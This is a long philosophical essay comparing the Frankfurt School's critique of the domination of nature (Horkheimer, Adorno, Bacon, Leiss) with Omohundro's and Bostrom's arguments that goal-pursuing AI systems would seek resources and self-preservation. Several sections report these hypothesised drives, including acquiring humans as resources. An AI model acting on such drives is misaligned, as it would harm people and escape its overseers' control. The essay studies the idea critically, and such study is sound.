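# The Domination of Nature and the Drive to Acquire Resources

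## The question and the terms it depends on

The domination of nature means treating the non-human world, and human impulses, as material to be controlled for use. The phrase is mainly associated with critical theory, the social philosophy that began at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt and is also called the Frankfurt School. Two of its central figures, Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno, held that modern reason is directed at mastering the world, and that this mastery over nature becomes power over people.

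The idea of a resource-acquisition drive comes from research on artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who named the drive, expected almost any capable system that pursues a goal to seek more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) unless something counteracted the tendency. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to the scale of the observable universe.

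Both literatures describe a drive to control and acquire more of the world, with no obvious stopping point, but they explain its origin differently. The social-form claim is that domination comes from particular relations among people and would end if those relations changed. The structural claim is that domination follows from the pursuit of goals, either on its own or under stated conditions, so both a just society and the builders of a machine would have to deal with it.

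### Two literatures, sixty years apart

Horkheimer became director of the Frankfurt institute in 1931. Two years later the state police occupied and closed its headquarters, and he lost his university chair, as the historian Helen Denham (1997) recounts in *The Cunning of Unreason and Nature's Revolt*. He and his colleagues went into exile. One of them, Walter Benjamin, killed himself in a Spanish border town in 1940 after a failed escape.

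Horkheimer and Adorno (1947) began *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in America in 1942 and dictated long stretches of it together. They dated the preface Los Angeles, May 1944, and Querido, a publisher in Amsterdam, brought the book out three years later. They wanted to explain why humanity was "sinking into a new kind of barbarism" when its technical means had never been greater. Part of their answer was that economic powers were extending society's domination over nature while the individual counted for less and less. They wrote that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightenment, by which they meant the whole movement of rational, disenchanting thought. But they also thought enlightenment carried the seed of its own reversal and would perish unless it reflected on this.

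Horkheimer gave his own version in lectures at Columbia University in the spring of 1944, which became the book *Eclipse of Reason*. In it he states the thesis that later writers took up: "Domination of nature involves the domination of man." The theme then faded, and Dahbour (2024), in *The domination of nature*, describes its neglect in present-day environmental philosophy.

Omohundro (2007) posted *The Basic AI Drives* on his website in November 2007. It appeared in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, then a small field that aimed to build machines with broad rather than narrow competence. By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a companion paper on self-improving systems, Omohundro (2007) named four of them: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In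 March 2008 he gave a ten-minute talk at the conference in Memphis, arguing that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. According to the transcript, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he told the audience that the argument applied to every system they had been discussing, whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea more cautiously as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals. Both men were reasoning about machines that nobody had yet built. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called the arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", which is fair.

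Omohundro started from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of economics, while the critical theorists started from Marx and Freud. A resemblance between their conclusions is no evidence that one influenced the other. Omohundro was also predicting what a single agent would do, whereas Horkheimer and Adorno were explaining something that had happened to a civilisation.

### Means, ends and numbers

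Instrumental reason is reasoning about the means to a given end, without judging the end. Someone uses it when they work out the fastest route to the airport without considering whether the trip is worth taking. Horkheimer called it subjective reason, the ability "to coordinate the right means with a given end". He contrasted it with objective reason, which was supposed to determine which ends deserved people's devotion. He argued that objective reason had declined and that concepts such as justice had come to depend on preference, majority opinion or force.

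Bostrom adopts as a working definition nearly the same concept that Horkheimer diagnosed as a mutilated form of reason. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, that is, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He leaves open whether a fully rational agent would need something more, because he wants to predict what a system will do, and a system can be very good at pursuing a pointless goal. Neither usage refutes the other, but "rational" is a term of praise only in Horkheimer's.

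A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve something else. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone does this for its own sake, but people with very different lives do it because not filing causes trouble that interferes with whatever they care about. He prefers this example to talk of "drives" because nobody feels an urge to file. The resource-acquisition "drive" likewise means that an agent has reason to acquire resources, whether or not it feels greed.

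A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an observer can describe the agent as choosing the highest expected number. In symbols, the agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o),$$

where $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given the action and $U(o)$ is its number. Take the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Let staying dry with free hands score 10, staying dry with an umbrella 8, and getting soaked 0. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and taking it scores 8, so the agent takes it. At a 10% chance of rain, leaving it scores 9 and the umbrella stays at home. Omohundro brings in utility functions because realistic agents have goals that conflict: a robot that values both chess and checkers needs some common scale on which to trade one against the other.

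Anything the function does not score, whether a rock, a meadow or a neighbour, counts only through its effects on what the function does score. This is why Omohundro says that, in getting resources, "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt".

### Using, controlling, acquiring, dominating

Critical theorists write about domination, while Omohundro and Bostrom write about acquisition. Much confusion comes from treating these terms as interchangeable, and from assuming that use or control alone amounts to either.

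Using something means benefiting from it, while controlling it means deciding what happens to it. Engels distinguished the two in a passage that Denham quotes, saying that an animal merely uses external nature, whereas humans change it to serve their ends and so master it. Acquiring something here means holding it and excluding others from it. William Leiss, a later critical theorist, combined control and exclusion in his account of what mastering nature has meant in everyday life.

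Domination is the hardest of these terms to define. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Domination* (2018) reports that theorists broadly agree it is an unconstrained and unjust power that lets agents or systems define other agents or control the conditions in which they act. This is a relation among people. Critical theorists use "the domination of nature" more widely, to cover both outer nature (the non-human world) and inner nature (human impulses and desires). In their sense, someone who trains himself to ignore exhaustion to keep pace with a machine is mastering nature in his own body.

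A farmer uses the soil of his field, controls what grows in it and usually holds a legal title that keeps other people off. Whether he also dominates the field depends on how domination is defined. Arias-Maldonado (2019), in *Domination in the Anthropocene*, counts any interference with the autonomous unfolding of living beings, sentient or not, as domination. By that definition the farmer dominates both the crop and the weeds, and Arias-Maldonado concedes that one can barely imagine abolishing such domination. Horkheimer objected more narrowly to the reduction of nature to "mere stuff". Denham shows that he never held that all human modification of nature was wrong, and in the 1930s he had even looked forward to the mastery of nature under a common plan, once class divisions were gone. Dahbour, in *From Political Ecology to Critical Theory, and back again*, likewise distinguishes domination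 from the mere use of things as means. On this view a farmer can plough without dominating, though nobody in this literature supplies a test for exactly when use becomes domination.

Controlling a river is different from using it or consuming its water. A ferryman uses a river without controlling it, while a dam operator controls the flow but may use up hardly any water. In asking what can be dominated, Arias-Maldonado sets aside rivers themselves and considers only the fish. "Neorepublican" philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that an unchecked capacity to interfere is enough for domination. They would argue that an operator who can shut the gate whenever he likes dominates the farmers downstream, even in years when he leaves it open. Critics reply that, by this definition, domination is nearly everywhere, and some of them reserve the word for power that someone actually abuses.

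Control can also be less complete than it looks. In a review of the political scientist James C. Scott's last book, Sherrell (2026) says Scott originally planned it as a study of Burma's Ayeyarwady river. The study would have ended by asking what happens when a civilisation tries to dominate a system it does not, and perhaps cannot, understand. An attempt at domination may therefore fail to achieve control and still do plenty of damage.

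Fencing a common changes who may graze sheep there, but it need not change the land. The excluded villagers lose a convenience if there is open pasture nearby, but if there is none, they may have to work for the man with the fence on his terms. Exclusive acquisition has then become power over people. The nineteenth-century labour movement made this complaint about industry, arguing that where a few own the land and tools, a worker cannot produce "without giving himself a boss, or master".

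A probe that lands on an uninhabited asteroid and turns it into computers has used, controlled and acquired it, but has dominated nobody on the encyclopedia's definition. Arias-Maldonado's definition doesn't apply either, because nothing on the asteroid is alive. The case matters because it is so close to Bostrom's main one, the colonisation of a large part of the observable universe, which he describes on the explicit assumption that no intelligent life is there already. Acquisition on the largest scale could therefore in principle harm no one. But Bostrom points out that latecomers may find nothing left. He also notes that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources", so the reasoning that leads an agent to acquire the asteroid applies to people too. An argument for acquiring a resource becomes an argument for domination when somebody else needs the resource, is in the way of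 acquiring it, or is made of it.

Adorno would still have objected to the asteroid case. In a line from 1951 that Dahbour quotes, he imagined a society free enough to leave possibilities unused, instead of storming off under "a confused compulsion to the conquest of strange stars". He thought the wrong lay in the compulsion, so it would remain even if the stars were empty.

### Whether a thing without a will can be a victim

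Theorists of domination in the analytic tradition mostly answer no. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, nobody in that debate disputes that only agents can be dominated, and the weather dominates us only metaphorically, because a complaint of domination is a complaint against other people.

Environmental philosophers dispute it. In *Eco-Emancipation*, the political theorist Sharon Krause (2023) adopts the idea of domination as arbitrary power and observes that modern democracies restrain such power over people but offer few such protections to the rest of nature. *Listening to the Nonhuman World*, an essay in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, discusses her alongside the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who writes that "No non-human animal escapes human domination." Eric Katz goes further and calls for respect for the autonomy of nature as such, including natural systems.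 He treats autonomy as the opposite of domination, though he has also admitted that his use of the two notions was "fairly uncritical".

The case is easiest to make for animals. A caged bird is trying to do things that the cage prevents. A river is harder. If its autonomy consists in running where it would run without interference, then an asteroid in its orbit has autonomy too, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Arias-Maldonado avoids this by limiting autonomy to living things, but that includes bacteria, so washing one's hands would count as domination. Jason Brennan, in *Dominating Nature*, instead applies Hegel's account of master and slave, in which the master wants recognition from someone he has made unfit to give it. Brennan says he means this as a metaphor, because nature cannot respect anybody.

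Whether nature can literally be dominated depends on what makes domination wrong, which is disputed. If domination requires a victim with ends of its own, the phrase "domination of nature" is literal for people and many animals but figurative for rivers and rocks. If it requires only power exercised without accepting any limit, the phrase can be literal for all of nature. Horkheimer and Adorno's thesis does not depend on which view is right, because they claim that mastery over things leads to the domination of people, who can be victims under either definition.

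Theorists also disagree about whether something without a will can dominate. Neorepublicans say that only an agent who acts on beliefs and desires can do so. Others allow that markets, social norms or the software that schedules warehouse shifts can dominate with no agent behind them. The dispute about the word "agent" therefore also affects the AI side of the comparison, though it will matter little to someone who loses water or land to a machine.

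### Four possible answers

The boldest answer to the central question is that pursuing any goal is enough by itself to lead an agent to domination. Taken literally, this is false, or at least too strong. *Basic AI drives*, a page on the wiki of LessWrong, an online community that discusses AI risk, mentions a counterexample, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Omohundro himself writes "almost all goals", and defenders of that claim need to explain how goals are distributed for "almost all" to mean something. The other side makes bold claims too. Horkheimer and Adorno wrote in their preface that a tendency to self-destruction had been inherent in rationality "from the first", which does not sound like a remark about capitalism.

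A more careful answer adds conditions, and Bostrom's paper gives many. Acquiring resources is worthwhile when an agent's technology lets it gather them easily and turn them into something useful. It may not be worthwhile for an agent without that technology, or for one whose rivals have already taken the available resources. His clearest case is a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level with no serious rival. A goal is bounded if a limited amount of resources could fully meet it, as with boiling one kettle of water. An obvious further condition is that the agent's goal is not bounded, though Bostrom doubts that even a bounded goal would limit acquisition if acquiring more had no downside for the agent.

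The cause may instead be competition between agents. Perhaps none of them wants to expand, but those that hold back lose out to those that do not. Omohundro describes economic competition and natural selection as pressures against wasteful behaviour, because rivals exploit it. Some readers find a similar idea in Marx, that a producer must make whatever is most profitable or be driven from the market, whatever he thinks is worth making. This explanation does not fit neatly under either the structural or the social-form claim. It is closer to the structural claim if goal-pursuers are bound to become rivals, and closer to the social-form claim if a treaty, a law or common ownership could end the rivalry.

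The remaining answer is that a particular kind of society is responsible. Horkheimer wrote that humanity's attack on everything it excludes from itself "derives from interhuman relationships rather than from innate human qualities". Dahbour argues that instrumental attitudes to nature run through much of European history, but that wholesale destruction of species and ecosystems began only when those attitudes were combined with the accumulation of capital. On this view, people with the same machines but different social relations would behave differently.

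Some of these answers predict different behaviour from a lone agent with mature technology and nobody to fear. If rivalry is the only cause, the agent will stop acquiring resources when it has enough. Bostrom expects it to continue, using whatever it can reach to build defences and check its work. Horkheimer's position yields no direct prediction, because he denied that critical thought could start from an isolated individual. He held that its subject was always a definite person in real relations with other people, with a class and with nature.

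## Bacon and mastery over nature in Dialectic of Enlightenment

Francis Bacon (1561–1626), an English lawyer and statesman, argued for a new experimental science that he promised would make human beings masters of nature. Horkheimer and Adorno begin *Dialectic of Enlightenment* with him. Their first chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, presents him as having stated the programme of modern knowledge before anyone carried it out. Some historians think Horkheimer and Adorno got Bacon badly wrong.

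### What Bacon wanted

Horkheimer and Adorno open with a passage from an early work in which Bacon praises knowledge. Bacon wrote that "the sovereignty of man lieth hid in knowledge", along with many things that kings cannot buy with their treasure or take by force. He thought people had discovered printing, artillery and the compass more or less by luck, and he wondered what they might find if they looked on purpose. For the present, they had plenty of theories about nature but little power over it: "we govern nature in opinions, but we are thrall unto her in necessity". He proposed that people let nature guide their inventions and so come to command it in practice.

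Bacon again pairs command with obedience in *The New Organon* (1620), his main book on method. He calls man "the servant and interpreter of Nature", who can do only as much as he has observed. "Nature to be commanded must be obeyed", he writes, because someone who does not know the cause cannot produce the effect. He adds that people can only put bodies together or take them apart, and nature does the rest from within. A brewer, for example, mixes malt, water and yeast, but the yeast does the fermenting. Yet in the preface Bacon also invites readers who want "to overcome, not an adversary in argument, but nature in action", which fits poorly with his description of man as nature's servant.

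Near the end of the first book of *Novum Organum*, Bacon ranks three kinds of ambition. He considers it vulgar to want more power for yourself in your own country. Wanting more power for your country over other countries has more dignity, he says, but is just as greedy. The noblest ambition, if it can be called ambition, is to enlarge "the power and empire of mankind in general over the universe". In the same aphorism, where he also praises gunpowder, Bacon says he rates inventors so highly partly because political reform seldom comes without violence, while inventions help people everywhere and hurt nobody.

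Bacon anticipated the objection that people would put the new arts to wicked or luxurious uses. He replied that courage, strength, beauty, wealth and even light can be misused in the same way. Once mankind recovered its God-given rights over nature, he said, "right reason and true religion" would govern how it used them. William Leiss later emphasized this link between science and religion. Bacon's whole case depends on it, because he separates power over things from power over people and trusts something outside science to maintain the separation. Horkheimer and Adorno deny that the two can be kept separate.

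### The argument in six steps

*The Concept of Enlightenment* is a dense chapter that returns repeatedly to the same points and does not number the steps of its argument. Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People start out afraid of what they do not know. Horkheimer and Adorno suppose that something strange in nature first drew a cry of terror, and that the cry became its name and later the name of a spirit or god. Myths then told people where things came from, so myth was already a kind of explanation, and science went on with the job. "Humans believe themselves free of fear when there is no longer anything unknown." This is why the authors call enlightenment "mythical fear radicalized". Even in mathematics, they remark, the unknown quantity in an equation becomes something familiar before anyone has found its value.

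2. The knowledge that gets rid of fear is the knowledge that gives control. Bacon had written that knowledge should aim at "operation", an effective procedure, and not at "satisfaction, which men call truth". Horkheimer and Adorno conclude that people study nature in order to learn how to use it "to dominate wholly both it and human beings". They bring his three inventions up to date: the radio is a refined printing press, the dive bomber a more effective cannon and remote control a more reliable compass. They were writing in 1944, so the dive bomber was no figure of speech.

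3. Controlling things in general means treating them as alike. When worshippers killed a hind in place of a daughter, the animal already stood for something else, but this particular hind was holy and they could not swap it for another. A laboratory rabbit is one specimen among many, and any other rabbit would do. The authors call this "universal fungibility", fungible things being those that can replace one another, as banknotes can. Number makes it possible in science, and they think the market does the same when it puts unlike goods on a single scale.

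4. Once things have lost their particular qualities, all that remains to know about them is what someone can do with them. Nature becomes "a substrate of domination", an underlying stuff that is everywhere the same and is there to be worked on. The authors compare this way of knowing with a dictator's, who knows people "to the extent that he can manipulate them".

5. Survival becomes the only measure of reason. The authors quote Spinoza's claim that the effort to preserve oneself is the first and only basis of virtue, and they call it the true maxim of all Western civilisation. Reason then becomes purely instrumental, "a universal tool for the fabrication of all other tools". Drunkenness, worship and losing oneself in a pleasure or a thought all start to look like relapses into a more primitive life.

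6. People turn the same control on themselves and on each other. To survive in an industrial economy, they have to mould themselves "to the technical apparatus body and soul". "Animism had endowed things with souls; industrialism makes souls into things." So the flight from nature's power ends in a different subjection, and the hold of the social system over people tightens with every step they take away from nature.

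The first step is speculation about prehistory, and there is no prospect of finding evidence about the original cry of terror. The third step does not by itself establish the fourth, because someone can treat things as interchangeable for one purpose without thinking that this is all they are. A vet who weighs a dog to work out a dose still knows whose dog it is. Omohundro's robot, which needs a common scale to trade chess against checkers, is a harmless case of the same operation. The argument is stronger if Horkheimer and Adorno mean whole institutions rather than individuals, since a slaughterhouse processes animals without regard to whose they are.

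The sixth step matters most, and the chapter supports it in two conflicting ways. One is that human beings are also part of nature, so there is no reason for a method of controlling nature to exclude them. Dialectic of Enlightenment says that the rulers of its day train the unemployed as guards and keep them in reserve as material for grand designs. Bostrom's remark that human beings are physical resources follows the same logic.

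The other supporting argument reverses the order and puts power over people first. According to Horkheimer and Adorno, a thinker's detachment from things rests on the distance a ruler gains by having other people handle them. They quote a description of Odysseus as a landowner with a large, graded staff of herdsmen, who looks out at a thousand fires in the evening and goes quietly to bed. Such a man deals with orders and totals and never has to handle the animals himself. Abstract thinking would then be a product of societies with masters and servants, and the sixth step would belong before the third. Horkheimer and Adorno assert both orders and never choose between them, although the choice matters for deciding whether domination comes from goals or from society.

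### Odysseus and the Sirens

Horkheimer and Adorno take their own example from Book XII of the *Odyssey*. The Sirens sing to passing ships, and nobody who hears them can get away. They claim to know everything that has ever happened, including all that Odysseus went through at Troy. Horkheimer and Adorno read the song as an invitation to lose oneself in the past. In their reading, Odysseus has become a single, purposeful person through long, hard discipline, and the Sirens offer to release him from it.

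Circe has warned Odysseus about the Sirens, and he finds two ways to get past them. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to row with all their might. He has himself tied to the mast so that he can listen, and has the ropes tightened as the song draws him more strongly. When he signals with his head for the men to untie him, they hear nothing and know only that the song is dangerous, so they leave him tied to save him and themselves.

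Dialectic of Enlightenment treats Odysseus's ship as a model of society. The rowers are workers, who must look straight ahead and ignore whatever lies to the side. Odysseus is the landowner and, later, the bourgeois, who can enjoy beauty only as long as it has no consequences. He listens to the Sirens as an audience listens to a concert, and his shouts to be freed have no more effect than applause. His mastery over the Sirens, who represent the pull of nature, therefore also involves mastery over his own longing and over his men.

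This harms Odysseus as well. *Dialectic of Enlightenment* uses Hegel's account of the lord and the bondsman, which Brennan also draws on. The lord puts a servant between himself and the thing, so he gets the pure enjoyment of it while the servant deals with its resistance. In time the lord loses touch with the work and even control over it: "The servant is subjugated in body and soul, the master regresses."

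Dialectic of Enlightenment calls the Sirens episode an allegory, and a poem is not evidence of how factories came to be. The allegory is still useful because it lets us separate the need for discipline from differences in rank, which Horkheimer and Adorno tend to run together. Sailors from any kind of society would have to be deaf or tied up to get past the Sirens, so the danger explains the discipline. But it doesn't determine who rows and who listens. The crew could have drawn lots for the mast, or everyone, including Odysseus, could have used wax. Odysseus listens while the others row because of his rank. Horkheimer and Adorno trace both art and forced labour to an "inescapable compulsion toward the social control of nature", which attributes too much to the danger and too little to Odysseus's position.

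### Does mind require mastery?

The chapter has the same trouble with mastery in general, which several passages make sound like part of the human condition. *Dialectic of Enlightenment* allows people only two options throughout history, to be ruled by nature or to rule it. In its account, thinking holds nature at a distance in order to arrange and master it, and a concept is like a hand tool, shaped to fit things where one can grip them. The book refers to "the mastery of nature, without which mind does not exist", and even allows that humanity may be unable to halt its flight from necessity "without forfeiting knowledge itself". If that is right, no revolution could end mastery, because it would have to end thinking too.

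A few pages later, *Dialectic of Enlightenment* blames society, not technology as such, for standing in the way of a better life: "The fault lies in a social context which induces blindness." It criticizes the socialists for agreeing too early that necessity is eternal. It also argues that language, weapons and machines are instruments of power which everyone must be able to take hold of, and that this already counts against the few who want to rule by them. The last paragraph returns to Bacon and argues that the compulsion he attributed to unmastered nature has turned out to be power itself, and that knowledge "can now devote itself to dissolving that power".

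I think the two sets of passages can be reconciled only by separating mastery from the claim to mastery. Just after saying that mind cannot exist without mastering nature, Horkheimer and Adorno say that a mind which admits it is a form of power can give up the claim that had enslaved it to nature. So all thinking involves some control over nature, but control that recognises nothing outside itself could change. This charitable reading puts them between the structural claim and the social-form claim. It also leaves a large gap, because they never say what a mill or a hospital would do differently if the people who ran it had given up the claim to mastery.

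*Dialectic of Enlightenment* says that "magic like science is concerned with ends", but that the magician pursues them by imitation and does not stand back from the object. A shaman addresses this wind, this rain or the demon inside this sick person, not "materials or specimens". The book is not nostalgic for magic, which it also calls "bloody untruth". But its account implies that someone can pursue goals without reducing the world to uniform material, so pursuing goals is not enough by itself to produce domination.

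A defender of the structural claim can answer that magical practices such as rain dances don't work. If the only methods that work reliably are those that reduce things to what is measurable and interchangeable, then domination follows from pursuing goals effectively, and a capable agent will end up dominating nature whatever society it comes from. Omohundro and Bostrom are interested in such agents. Horkheimer and Adorno have no direct reply to this argument. They would need to show that people can know nature well enough to live from it without knowing it only as material. In this chapter they hint at that possibility but do not describe it.

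*Language, Mythology, and Enlightenment* (Schmidt, 1998) compares the 1947 book with an earlier version, *Philosophische Fragmente*, a mimeographed typescript of over 300 pages that Horkheimer and Adorno circulated among friends in December 1944. Adorno removed much of the Marxist vocabulary when he prepared the text for the printer. "Capitalism" became "the economic system", "exploitation" became "enslavement" in one place and "injustice" in another, and "class society" became "society".

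That last change falls in the discussion of the rowers. In 1944 Horkheimer and Adorno wrote that the concrete working conditions in class society force people to conform. In 1947 they changed "class society" to "society". Schmidt says the later sentence makes a claim about all societies at all times, which slightly overstates the change, because the next sentence is about "industrial society". But he is right about the general effect of the revisions, which made the argument in the published book more universal and more hopeless than the original.

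Schmidt doubts that Horkheimer and Adorno had changed their minds, and he attributes the revisions to caution. They were exiles with little confidence in their future, and Horkheimer was touchy about anyone calling the institute Marxist. The last article in a memorial volume for Walter Benjamin was Horkheimer's own radical essay defending workers' councils. Before a copy went to one colleague, he told his friend Leo Löwenthal to cut the essay out and blame a misprint.

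The draft therefore supports reading the chapter as an argument about a particular kind of society, but it does not settle the matter. None of the changes Schmidt lists affects the sentences about mind and mastery or about the choice between being subjected to nature and subjecting it, so those sentences did not come from cautious editing.

### Remembering nature

The hope in the chapter depends on the "remembrance of nature within the subject", the subject being the person who thinks and acts. Horkheimer and Adorno want people to remember that the reasoning mind is itself a piece of nature. They are not recommending a return to the land. They say that all mystical union with nature is a deception, and they have only contempt for the "neopagans" of Nazi Germany.

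Suppose a man works late every night and believes that his reason is overruling his tired body. Remembrance, in the sense used in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, would be noticing that he is driven by the fear of going under, which is as bodily and as old as the tiredness. He had mistaken this fear for reason, so he was still under the compulsion he thought he had escaped. Once he sees this, he may still work late, but he will no longer think he has no choice.

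Horkheimer and Adorno do not reject enlightenment, because they think only reason can assess the damage it has done. Concepts distance people from nature, but reflecting on concepts lets people see how great that distance is and what injustice it perpetuates. Jürgen Habermas later objected that such a sweeping critique of reason leaves the critic unable to rely on reason to make it.

Recognizing a drive does not free anyone from it. An artificial agent of the kind Omohundro describes might understand its own drives perfectly and go on acquiring resources, because understanding them would not change its utility function. Remembrance, the remedy Horkheimer and Adorno propose, can change what people do only if part of them already wants to stop. Horkheimer and Adorno seem to think that part exists. They say the fear of losing oneself has always gone with "a promise of joy", which Odysseus hears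 in the Sirens' song while tied to the mast. If they are right, remembrance suits beings who can feel the pull of that promise, and there is no particular reason to expect it to work on anything else.

### Whether this is fair to Bacon

An essay in The New York Review of Books describes how Bacon's reputation reversed. Enlightenment philosophers saw him as a hero who had beaten superstition, and Kant praised him in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Martin Heidegger and the Frankfurt School later cast him as the "arch villain" who had confused science with technology.

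Horkheimer and Adorno are unfair to Bacon on one point. They write that the knowledge he wanted has nothing to do with the joy of understanding, and that its users care only about domination. But Bacon says that practical results are "of more value as pledges of truth than from the benefit they confer". In the aphorism that ranks the three ambitions, he also says that seeing things as they are, without superstition or error, is worthier in itself than all the profit from discoveries. The chapter leaves this out, though one can doubt whether Bacon lived up to it.

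The more heated dispute is over whether Bacon described the study of nature as torture. In *The Death of Nature* (1980), the historian Carolyn Merchant argued that Bacon took much of his imagery from the courtroom and treated nature as a woman to be tortured by mechanical devices, in a way that strongly suggested the witch trials. Merchant (2006), in *The Scientific Revolution and The Death of Nature*, defended the book but agreed that Bacon had not used phrases such as "the torture of nature". She added that his followers had read him that way "with some justification", and she still held that he meant to extract truths from nature by constraint and force.

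Peter Pesic, her most persistent critic, went back to Bacon's treatment of Proteus, the sea god who changes shape when seized and answers questions only if the questioner holds on until he returns to his own form. Bacon used him as a figure for matter. In *Wrestling With Proteus* (1999), Pesic reads the story as a heroic struggle between equals, and takes the "vexation" of nature to be an encounter that tests and purifies both sides. In *Proteus Rebound* (2008), he adds that Bacon was sceptical about witchcraft and so was unlikely to model science on the witch trials. Pesic also found no programme of abusing nature in the writings of Bacon's successors.

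Scholars disagree about how to translate Bacon's Latin phrase *vexationes artium*. The two standard editions use "vexations of art", but Merchant (2012), in *Francis Bacon and the 'vexations of art'*, collected translators and scholars over four centuries who had preferred "torment" or "torture". A French version of 1800 describes nature as tormented and "comme torturée" (as if tortured) by art. Scholars on the other side take the verb to mean annoy, irritate or harass. The word had a harmless use in alchemy, where Paracelsus wrote a *Book of Vexations*. It also had darker associations, since a verse in the Latin Bible about *vexatio* bringing understanding was important in the age of the Inquisition. The Proteus myth also supports both readings. In Homer the heroes hold Proteus down with their arms, but Bacon followed Virgil, who adds fetters.

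Merchant concedes that nobody can say for certain what Bacon meant, and she settles on a "robust, interventionist" meaning. This reading is far removed from the witch trials and much easier to defend. Pesic has the better case on torture, because how later translators understood a word is evidence about Bacon's readers more than about Bacon. But Bacon's own account of nature supports Merchant on constraint. He divided nature into three states: free, thrown off her course, and "put in constraint", moulded and made new by human hands. His experiments take place in the third state.

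Even if Pesic is right about everything, that does not undermine anything Horkheimer and Adorno relied on, because they do not accuse Bacon of torturing nature. The only creature in torment in their chapter's account of science is the laboratory rabbit, and they object that the experimenter sees it as a mere specimen.

Bacon's insistence on obeying nature is a weaker defense of him than his supporters might hope. He treats obedience as a technique for gaining command, much as a safecracker has to respect how a lock works in order to open it. Horkheimer and Adorno already account for this technique when they say that reason triumphs over things by submitting to whatever is immediately at hand. A rule that told people to obey nature even when they gained no command by it would defend him better, but Bacon does not offer one.

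*Dialectic of Enlightenment* cannot keep Bacon as the culprit, but it hardly needs him in that role, because it finds the pattern of mastery over nature fully formed in Homer, two thousand years before Bacon was born. It needs only an early witness who, in its words, "well understood the scientific temper which was to come after him". Losing Bacon as the culprit still weakens the argument, because the chapter describes no actual experiment, mine or workshop in any detail. It argues about what science does to nature mainly from philosophers and poems, so if Bacon, its most important philosopher, turns out to be more complicated, it has little else to show how scientists really treat the things they study. Going back to Homer also makes it harder to hold capitalism responsible, although it leaves room to blame the much older division between people who own and people who serve.

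Horkheimer and Adorno's best point still holds, and they could have drawn it from Bacon himself. He trusted right reason and true religion to govern the use of power over nature. Neither comes from the science he was founding, which provides methods for producing effects but no way to decide which effects to want. If enlightenment has turned reason into a tool for any purpose and treats religion as one more superstition, as Horkheimer and Adorno claim, then people have inherited the power without the restraints he relied on. This argument doesn't depend on whether Bacon's verbs were gentle or cruel. He also wrote as though mankind in general would hold the new power, whereas Horkheimer and Adorno observed that entrepreneurs had it at their disposal.

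## William Leiss: power over nature as power over people

Horkheimer and Adorno claimed that mastery over nature becomes power over people, but they took their evidence mostly from Homer and Bacon. William Leiss, who studied under their colleague Herbert Marcuse, had a more practical explanation. He argued that people who control part of the natural world can usually keep others away from it, and that the others may need it to live.

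Leiss was a graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, in the mid-1960s. He finished his dissertation in 1969 and published it in 1972 as *The Domination of Nature*. Denham notes that Leiss relied on historians of science at least as much as on the economics, philosophy and psychoanalysis that earlier critical theorists had used. The first four chapters cover the history of the idea of mastering nature, and the last four cover science, technology and what Leiss calls, with a question mark, the liberation of nature.

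Leiss treats the domination of nature as an ideology, meaning a belief that helps to hide how a society works. *William Fleiss [sic], The Domination of Nature (1)* (Dumain, 2009) summarises a preface in which Leiss asserts an "inextricable bond" between the domination of nature and the domination of man, and says that the idea of human mastery over nature kept people from noticing new kinds of domination among themselves. The phrase "man conquers nature" suggests that everyone wins. Leiss points out that the idea developed alongside social contract theory, which also described society as an agreement among equals although its members were unequal.

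### Bacon and the Fall

Leiss thought there was "no more important original source" for the idea of mastery than Christian thought. But he did not fully accept the historian Lynn White's view that Christianity was at the root of the ecological crisis. Christianity had dominated Europe for many centuries before modern science, so it could not by itself explain the new methods and experiments. Leiss thought Bacon was the writer who joined Christianity to the new science.

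Bacon ends *Novum Organum*, in the last aphorism of its second book, with the story of the Fall. He says that when Adam and Eve disobeyed God, humanity lost both its innocence and its dominion over creation. He thinks people can partly recover their innocence in this life through religion and faith, and their dominion through the arts and sciences.

This division of labour made technical power look morally harmless. If God gave people dominion, trying to regain it is not pride. And if religion deals with the moral damage, a scientist's only moral duty is to do science properly. Bacon also held that Adam fell by wanting the knowledge of good and evil, and that his knowledge of nature had been innocent. According to Dumain, Leiss saw this as an early form of the modern separation of facts from values. Later generations dropped the theology but still considered power over nature innocent, and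 they expected more of it to bring social peace by itself.

Leiss found the same confidence in *New Atlantis*, Bacon's unfinished story about an island with a great research institute. Thomas More had made his *Utopia* depend on moral progress, but Bacon assumes that his scientists are responsible. *William Leiss on Technology* (Finlay, 1986) reports that Leiss also noticed that Bacon never mentions democratic rule, although he promises the benefits of science to all mankind. The scientists on Bacon's island decide among themselves which inventions to publish and keep some even from the state, so a few people hold the mastery of nature that the story was written to promote, and they can withhold it from everyone else.

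### Two natures

Bacon's hope depends on an inference from success in science to success in society. Leiss disputes that inference by distinguishing the nature of everyday experience, such as fields, rivers and weather, from the abstract, universal and mathematical nature that the physical sciences study. He took much of this distinction from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who argued that modern science works with an idealised world of measurable objects and can explain little about the world of ordinary life.

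Falling water shows the difference. Physicists calculate the power it carries as

$$P=\rho g Q H,$$

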